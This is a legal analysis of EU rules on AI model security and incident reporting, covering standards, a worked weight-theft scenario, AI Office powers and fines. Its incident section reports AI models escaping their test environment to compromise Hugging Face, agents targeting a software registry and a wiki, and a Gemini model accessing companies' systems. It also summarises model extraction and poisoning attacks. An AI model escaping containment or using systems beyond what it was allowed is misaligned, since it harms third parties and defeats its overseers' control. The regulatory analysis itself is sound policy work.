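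Each of these would let more outsiders use powerful models, some of them unreleased. An evaluator doesn't normally need the weights, because it can send its tests to the provider's servers. But it may need a version of the model without the usual safety restrictions, to test its most dangerous capabilities. A hacker who stole the evaluator's password could use that version too. Recital 115 of the AI Act lists unauthorised access alongside theft, so the provider would have to control these accounts as carefully as those of its own engineers. A good blueprint could help by setting common rules for them.

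The Commission presents the plan as a complement to the AI Act, NIS2, the CRA and DORA. The plan promotes compliance with those laws without changing how they fit together.

### Three standards for AI security

Since ISO/IEC 27001 first appeared, standards bodies have also produced documents specifically about AI.

| Standard | Content | Theft of model weights | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282, a European draft | Cybersecurity of AI systems, in support of Article 15 of the AI Act | Relevant mainly as an attack on an AI system's confidentiality | Mostly the maker's own assessment; a presumption of conformity with Article 15 if the Commission cites the finished standard |
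| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Covered, with "proportionate" protection for confidential weights | An assessor can check a company against it, but the result has no special status under the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Covered as a threat, without a required level of protection | None, because it contains guidance instead of requirements |

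"Model theft" can mean two different attacks. In the first, an intruder copies the file of weights. Locks, encryption and access controls help protect against this. In the second, called *model extraction*, a customer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, producing an imitation without touching the original file. Defences against extraction include limits on the number of questions and software that spots unusual patterns of use.

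Much of the material in AI security standards covers extraction and other attacks specific to AI models. The model security duty covers these attacks as well as theft of the model file, which is more serious because the thief gets the full model. Providers will often learn more about preventing such theft from an ordinary security standard and RAND's report than from an AI security standard.

CEN and CENELEC are developing **prEN 18282** at the Commission's request to support the high-risk requirements. It must address the attacks listed in Article 15, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. The maker of a recruitment program could use it to choose and test its defences. A provider of a systemic-risk model could use the same methods, for example to check its training data for tampering, but would gain no presumption of conformity under Article 55.

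Delays have affected the whole set of AI Act standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the work, including the option to publish a standard without a separate final vote if its draft had already won enough support. They were trying to avoid leaving companies with legal requirements and no agreed way to meet them. However, skipping that vote removes a last chance for national experts to catch mistakes.

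ETSI, the third of the EU's official standards bodies, mainly works on telecommunications. In December 2025 it published **ETSI EN 304 223**, which builds on a voluntary code from the UK government. The standard has 13 principles across five stages of an AI system's life. For example, companies must keep an inventory of their AI assets, control access to models and training systems, use separate environments for development, and delete models securely when they retire them. A developer that offers an API must also defend it against attacks, and the standard suggests doing this by limiting how fast customers can send requests.

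This makes it the most useful of the three for protecting weights. It covers models as well as finished systems, and it treats the weights as something a company may need to keep secret. Following it would also help a company make progress on several of the Code's measures that ordinary standards match only partly, such as tracking copies of the model.

But "proportionate", like "adequate" in Article 55, doesn't specify which attackers a company must stop. Two developers could both follow the ETSI standard even if one defended only against a lone criminal and the other against a foreign intelligence service. The standard is a baseline for all kinds of AI, including a shop's customer service bot, so it could hardly require everyone to defend against an intelligence service. A provider that used it under the Code would still need a Security Goal.

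ETSI EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, despite the "EN" in its name. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and ETSI developed EN 304 223 separately.

**ISO/IEC 27090** describes threats such as data poisoning, model extraction and attempts to recover private training data from a model's answers, and suggests ways to detect and reduce them. It had reached the draft stage by 2025, and ISO's catalogue shows whether a final edition has been published.

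ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it, but it could make an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate more informative. A company may add its own controls to the 93 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. For example, a provider could use the guidance to write a control requiring an alert whenever one customer's questions look like an extraction attempt. If it listed the control in its Statement of Applicability, the auditor could ask for the alert records. The AI Office would learn more from that audit than from one that covered only the standard controls. However, the provider would have to choose to add the control, because an auditor cannot normally force it to.

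### No standard for Article 55 is in sight

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties of model providers. The phrase "as applicable" gives the Commission some choice about whether and when to request a standard for models. It does not appear to have published a request that covers Article 55.

*The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a 2025 presentation by Gross, a senior AI Office official, lists ten subjects for harmonised standards, including cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it refers to the Code of Practice instead.

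According to Gross, the EU's principle is "international first", but only if a standard fits the AI Act's objectives and covers the same type of risks. ISO/IEC 27001 would have trouble meeting the second condition for model weights, because a company can comply with it while assessing only the risks to itself. The Commission could still build on the standard by adding a rule that companies must also assess harm to others.

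### What a harmonised standard would do to the Code

A harmonised standard for Article 55 would weaken the Code's legal position, because providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance only "until a harmonised standard is published". It makes more sense to read this as meaning that a security standard should replace only the Code's security measures, since the presumption of conformity extends only as far as a standard covers the duties. Read literally, the words could end the Code's role for every duty in Article 55 as soon as any standard appeared, even one limited to cybersecurity. Providers would then lose their agreed way of showing that they assess systemic risks, with nothing to take its place.

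The Code would probably influence the standard that replaced it. The people writing the standard would have the 25 security objectives in Appendix 4 as a starting point, and signatories would have practical experience with them. The AI Office must also encourage revisions of the Code in light of emerging standards, so the two texts could converge before the standard was finished.

The standard would mainly give providers legal certainty, because complying with it would create a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. Meta and other companies that refused to sign the Code could use the standard on the same terms as signatories. Auditors might also be able to check providers against it, which would give the industry its first certificate for the security of advanced AI models.

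That certainty would benefit the public only if the standard were demanding enough. If it required defences against the Code's minimum attackers, ten professionals with €1 million, but not against states, a provider of one of the world's most capable models could meet the standard even though a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights. Under the Code, the AI Office can ask why the provider's Security Goal leaves out such an attacker, but under the standard it would first have to overcome the presumption that the provider's security was adequate.

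A standard could avoid this by setting several levels of protection and requiring the higher ones for more capable models. It would also need regular revision as attackers' AI tools improve. Standards bodies tend to work slowly. The Commission first requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and three years later legislators were still citing delays to the standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. If the Commission requested a standard for Article 55 in early 2027, a usable one could easily take until 2030.

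If the Commission requests a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, it can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications". Meeting them also creates a presumption of conformity. But the Commission must normally request a standard first, so the lack of a request delays common specifications as well as standards.

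## July 2026 onwards: Incident reporting and enforcement under several laws at once

Four laws may require a developer to report stolen model weights. NIS2 and the CRA set the shortest deadline, 24 hours. NIS2 is also clearer than the AI Act that developers must report a theft of weights alone. In July 2026 an incident involving OpenAI showed how uncertain some of these duties are, and on 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce those in the AI Act.

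### What each law requires

All the first deadlines below run from the moment a company becomes aware of the incident, which may be weeks after the break-in.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | First report | Follow-up | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident | National incident response team (CSIRT) or NIS2 authority | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
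| CRA, Article 14 | A flaw in the company's product that an attacker is exploiting | National CSIRT and ENISA, through a shared platform | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| CRA, Article 14 | A severe incident affecting the product's security | The same | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible | Missing details, in stages | No fixed deadline |
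| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | A serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | Not specified |
| The Code, Commitment 9 | A serious incident involving the model | The same | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution |

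The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. The Act's main requirements apply 15 months later. The GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach is still 72 hours, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend it to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches.

The Code's deadlines apply only to signatories. A company that has not signed must work out for itself what "without undue delay" means. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories also commit to tracking, documenting, reporting and correcting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including before deployment. Recital (j) of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* justifies this early work on the grounds that the relevant records may be scattered or overwritten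 by the time a company notices an incident. Under the same recital, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The AI Act limits double reporting for some high-risk AI systems, but not for systemic-risk models. Where another law already has equivalent reporting rules for a high-risk system, the AI Act requires the maker to report only violations of fundamental rights. Under draft guidance summarised by Taylor Wessing (2025), the maker reports other incidents, such as harm to health, under the other law.

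### A theft of weights, hour by hour

Suppose a developer has its main EU establishment in Ireland, and Ireland's NIS2 law is in force. The developer has signed the Code, sells a chatbot app and provides a cloud service through its API. Its systemic-risk model runs on the servers behind the app, which count as part of the app under the CRA. An intruder gets in through an unknown flaw in the developer's own server software.

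| Time | What happens | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 09:00 | A monitoring tool flags 200 gigabytes leaving the servers | None yet |
| Monday, 11:00 | Staff confirm that an intruder used the flaw to copy the weights | The NIS2, CRA and Code deadlines start to run |
| Monday, 17:00 | Logs show that the intruder also copied 10,000 customers' conversations | The GDPR deadline starts to run |
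| Tuesday, 11:00 | Staff are still looking for other ways in | NIS2 early warning; CRA early warnings about the flaw and the incident |
| Thursday, 11:00 | The developer has a first estimate of the damage | NIS2 notification; CRA notifications about the flaw and the incident |
| Thursday, 17:00 | The developer knows which customers to contact | GDPR notification |
| Saturday 6 March | The developer has reconstructed most of the attack | First report under the Code |
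| Friday 12 March | The developer releases a fix | CRA final report on the flaw due by 26 March |
| Early April | The investigation continues | NIS2 and CRA final incident reports; first update under the Code |

That makes eight filings in the first five days, although the CRA platform may let the developer combine some of them. The developer may also have to warn customers. An authority could argue that the developer should have understood the problem at 09:00, so a careful company would count the deadlines from the first alert.

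The early warnings are short. In the one required by NIS2, the developer must say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. In the 72-hour notification, it adds an initial assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the intruder. The AI Office needs different information, including which model was involved and what part it played. The developer can attach the same timeline to every filing, but it cannot use the same form for all of them.

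The Code's final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved. This deadline is hard to apply to stolen weights, because the developer cannot get the copy back even if it fixes the security flaw within days. If "resolved" means that the danger is over, the developer might have to send the four-weekly updates indefinitely. It would be more workable to treat the incident as resolved once the developer has removed the intruder, fixed the cause and done what it can to limit misuse, and to report any later misuse of the stolen copy as a new incident.

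If the intruder instead takes the weights from the training cluster through a flaw in storage software bought from another company, the software's maker must file the CRA report, because the flaw is in its product. The developer should tell the maker quickly, since other customers are exposed too. The developer may still have to file a GDPR report even if the intruder touched no customer records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of that data from it.

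### Is a theft without further harm reportable?

Now suppose that the intruder takes only the weights. The service keeps running, no customer loses data and nobody has yet misused the copy.

Under NIS2, the theft of unreleased weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce would normally be a significant incident for cloud providers, search engines and the other digital services covered by Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690. Under Article 3 of that regulation, an incident is significant if it has led, or could lead, to trade secrets being taken out of the company's systems (exfiltration). A direct financial loss of more than €500,000, or 5% of annual turnover if that is lower, is also enough, and the cost of the investigation alone might exceed that threshold.

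Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A developer that left its weights in an open folder could therefore argue that they were never a trade secret and that it had nothing to report. That argument would be unwise, because it would amount to admitting a breach of the security duties in both NIS2 and the AI Act.

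A more serious difficulty is that the trade secrets must belong to the company that NIS2 covers. If an Irish subsidiary runs the cloud service and its US parent owns the weights, the subsidiary could say that it has lost no trade secret of its own. It would still have to check whether the incident met the financial test or affected its customers.

The AI Act is less clear about whether theft counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft with no further consequences could qualify only as serious harm to property.

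A provider could object to reporting because copying a file leaves the original intact, so it is doubtful that the theft harmed any property. It could also object that the definition seems to cover harm caused by an AI system, whereas here the model was the target. In favour of reporting, the weights lose much of their commercial value once a competitor has them, and "indirectly" is a broad word. Waiting until a stolen model hurts somebody would also defeat the purpose of the duty, because by then the AI Office could no longer warn anyone.

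The Code largely settles whether signatories must report the exfiltration of model weights, because it expressly includes this among the incidents to be reported within five days, whether the weights are taken by an intruder or by the model itself. A non-signatory can reasonably argue that the AI Act does not require it to report such an incident, even though this is the kind that worries regulators most.

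### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

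Hugging Face was the victim, so the reporting duties under NIS2 and the GDPR fell on it first. It had to report the incident under NIS2 if one of its services was on the directive's lists, the responsible country had a NIS2 law in force, and the incident was significant. It had to report under the GDPR if the breach put people's data at risk.

OpenAI's reporting duty under NIS2 is harder to judge. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services on a network, and the network compromised here belonged mainly to someone else. OpenAI might have had to report the failure of its own test environment, but only if that failure was significant on its own.

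The CRA's reporting duty had not yet begun in July. If something similar happened today, the manufacturer of any software that the models broke into would have to decide whether a flaw was "actively exploited". The definition requires a "malicious actor", and whether a model that nobody told to attack counts as one is debatable. The manufacturer would do better to report anyway, because its other customers need the fix whether or not the attack was malicious.

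OpenAI's main duty was under the AI Act, and it notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Code's five-day reporting deadline covers cyberattacks as well as the theft of model weights. Whether OpenAI met that deadline depends on when it learned that its models were involved, not on when it told the public.

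OpenAI did not treat every incident the same way. Independent researchers reported in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September 2026). OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

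Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote that the company had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. Both could be right if OpenAI filed late.

### Why the next incident might go unreported

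Part of the problem is what counts as "serious". Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the word narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach appears to be the worst of its known incidents. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm in the website case. None of the Code's reporting deadlines apply when a model behaves in an unintended way without concrete consequences. Yet such near misses are often the least harmful way for a regulator to learn of a risk. The Code does ask signatories to take near misses into account when they assess risks, and a near miss can be a reason to review their safety framework, but neither step gets a report to the AI Office within days.

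The Act may also not apply before a model is released. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about what this means for a model that escapes. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing that a company does on purpose to gather data, and the Hugging Face breach was unplanned.

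OpenAI has said that an internal research model, never released, was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A provider in that position could argue that Article 55 never applied to the model. The argument is weaker in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and only the other model is described as unreleased. A provider cannot easily claim that a model already on the market is exempt because it was running in a test. But if the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the exemption could matter a great deal. The Code would still help, because signatories have committed to covering development, though a voluntary commitment cannot extend the Act itself.

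People outside the company may also never find out what happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation, and that the public learned of recent incidents through outside researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved. California has a similar problem, since officials there found that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

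An ISO/IEC 27001 audit might not fill these gaps, because a company's incident procedure may cover only attacks by people and omit how to decide whether to report an incident caused by its own model.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had three main powers over model providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as designed to escalate. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

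The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, says that an evaluation can include access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at least at the level that the provider's own employees have. For the model security duty, this means that an evaluator with an engineer's access could check directly whether one person can export the weights, instead of relying on a Statement of Applicability that says the company has a control against it.

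Such access also creates a risk, because the Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would trace the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Those logs are one of the main ways to notice somebody copying weights, so an intruder who took over an evaluator's account could be much harder to detect. The regulation requires outside experts to follow suitable security protocols. It would be sensible for the Commission to keep its own record of the access whenever it asks a provider to switch off these logs.

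In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then see the file, although only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read some confidential parts. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

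### How it has used these powers on security

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether the labs had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models and, above all, how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August 2026). A certificate for an API platform would show only a small part of how a lab prevents such theft.

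On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, asked about OpenAI's agents, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 9 October the Act's panel of scientific experts held a European Commission meeting partly about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

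By then the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests cover, among other things, whether labs run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, so the subject of the Code's sandbox measure is one of the first things the AI Office has asked about.

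In November the Commission contacted both companies again to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission does not appear to have imposed a fine or ordered a recall under these powers by early December.

How much further the AI Office can go depends partly on staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the enforcing unit at 36 people. They can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission has opened a channel for complaints. But the unit is too small to inspect every provider's training cluster, so it will depend heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter described by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check such statements, and Hungary has proposed placing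 EU safety teams inside the labs, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The shortage of inspectors also makes good outside audits more valuable to the AI Office.

### How large the fines can be

Each of these laws sets its maximum fine as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last column applies the percentages to a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

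| Law | Failure | Ceiling | At €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | Breach of a model provider's duties, or failure to answer the AI Office | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| NIS2, essential entities | Inadequate security measures or reporting | At least €10 million or 2% | €200 million |
| NIS2, important entities | The same | At least €7 million or 1.4% | €140 million |
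| CRA | Breach of the main security requirements or a manufacturer's core duties, including reporting | €15 million or 2.5% | €250 million |
| GDPR | Inadequate security or late notification | €10 million or 2% | €200 million |
| GDPR | Breach of basic principles, including confidentiality | €20 million or 4% | €400 million |

The NIS2 figures are the lowest maximum fines a member state may set, so national law may allow higher fines. The CRA figure already applies to failures to report and will apply to breaches of the main security requirements from December 2027.

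Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same ceiling for the AI Act and advises providers to document which of their models the AI Office can already enforce against, because models from before August 2025 are still in their transition period. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. This gives signatories some protection, though probably not much for a company that signed the Code and ignored it.

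A fine for the Hugging Face incident would raise a timing problem. OpenAI's duties had applied since August 2025, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after the breach. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for a weakness that continued after 2 August, or for an incomplete answer to one of its requests.

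### Can two authorities punish the same failure?

In the worked example, a single flaw exposes the developer to fines under four laws. Article 50 of the Charter prohibits trying or punishing somebody twice for the same offence. The prohibition can cover administrative fines if they are severe enough, as fines of hundreds of millions of euros very probably are.

Article 35 of NIS2 bars the NIS2 authority from fining a company for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined under the GDPR, though it can still order improvements. In the example, at a turnover of €10 billion, this lowers the theoretical maximum total from €1.15 billion to €950 million. No similar rule links NIS2 or the CRA to Article 101 of the AI Act, so the general case law applies.

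The EU's Court of Justice set out the current test on 22 March 2022 in two judgments. The first concerned bpost, the Belgian postal company. The postal regulator had fined it €2.3 million over a system of discounts, and a court later annulled that decision. The competition authority meanwhile fined it about €37.4 million over the same discounts. The Court held that the offence is the same if the company and the essential facts are the same, whatever each law calls it. A second set of proceedings can still be lawful, but only if:

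- the two laws pursue different legitimate aims;
- clear rules let the company foresee that both could apply, and provide for coordination between the authorities;
- the authorities did coordinate and acted close together in time;
- the penalties together are no heavier than the offence deserves.

In the second case, involving the sugar producer Nordzucker, the German and Austrian competition authorities had both pursued the same cartel. Because both were applying the same EU ban for the same purpose, the Court held that a second punishment could not be justified if the first decision had already covered the cartel's effects in the other country.

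A theft of model weights looks more like bpost than Nordzucker. The AI Office would protect the public from misuse of a dangerous model, while an NIS2 authority would protect the services customers depend on. These aims overlap but differ enough that both authorities could probably act. If two national NIS2 authorities fined the same company over the same servers, the case would be much closer to Nordzucker, although the main-establishment rule should usually prevent this for cloud and search services.

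Fines under both laws are most likely to fail the coordination test, because the AI Act has no procedure for the AI Office to coordinate its fines with an NIS2 authority. If the Irish authority fined the developer in 2027 and the Commission fined it over the same servers two years later without consulting the Irish authority, the developer would have a good case for annulling the second fine. Whichever authority acts first should contact the other before its decision becomes final.

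Different authorities could fine a company for leaving a server unprotected and for failing to report the theft without raising this problem, because those are separate failures. Article 50 also applies only when both punishments fall on the same legal person. If the Commission fined an Irish company as the model's provider and a national authority fined its US parent for running the cloud service, neither company might be able to use the other's fine to contest its own.

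### Can the authorities share evidence?

An NIS2 authority that inspects a developer's servers may learn what the AI Office wants to know, such as how many administrators can read the model's weights. But Article 2(13) of NIS2 allows authorities to exchange confidential business information with the Commission only where this is necessary to apply NIS2, and helping to enforce the AI Act is a different purpose. The directive has specific rules for cooperating with data protection authorities and financial supervisors, but it does not mention the AI Office.

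Similar limits apply to information sent the other way. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep trade secrets confidential. It preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information but does not create new ones. Under Article 75, the AI Office can pass information about a model to a national authority that is investigating a high-risk AI system built on it. However, that authority enforces the AI Act, and in many countries a different body enforces NIS2.

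The rules on evidence do not yet support the European Commission's description, in a press release, of the AI Act, the CRA and NIS2 as parts of a single legal framework for cybersecurity. There is some informal contact through ENISA, which helps to run the CRA's reporting platform, receives anonymised summaries of NIS2 incidents and supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. This contact is enough to spot a trend, but not to prove a case against a particular company.

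The simplest legal way for an authority to get a report filed under another law is to ask the company for it. The AI Office can use Article 91 to request the provider's copies of its NIS2 and CRA reports if it needs them to assess compliance with Article 55. An NIS2 authority can use its own powers to request the documents it needs. Companies can refuse to answer questions that would force them to admit an infringement, but under the Court's case law they generally have to hand over existing documents.

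An authority that receives confidential information from another may also be able to act on it without using it as evidence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national authorities could not use information from a Commission competition inquiry as evidence in their own cases, but did not have to ignore it when deciding whether to open one. If the same approach applied here, an Irish inspector's concerns could prompt the AI Office to send the developer its own request for information.
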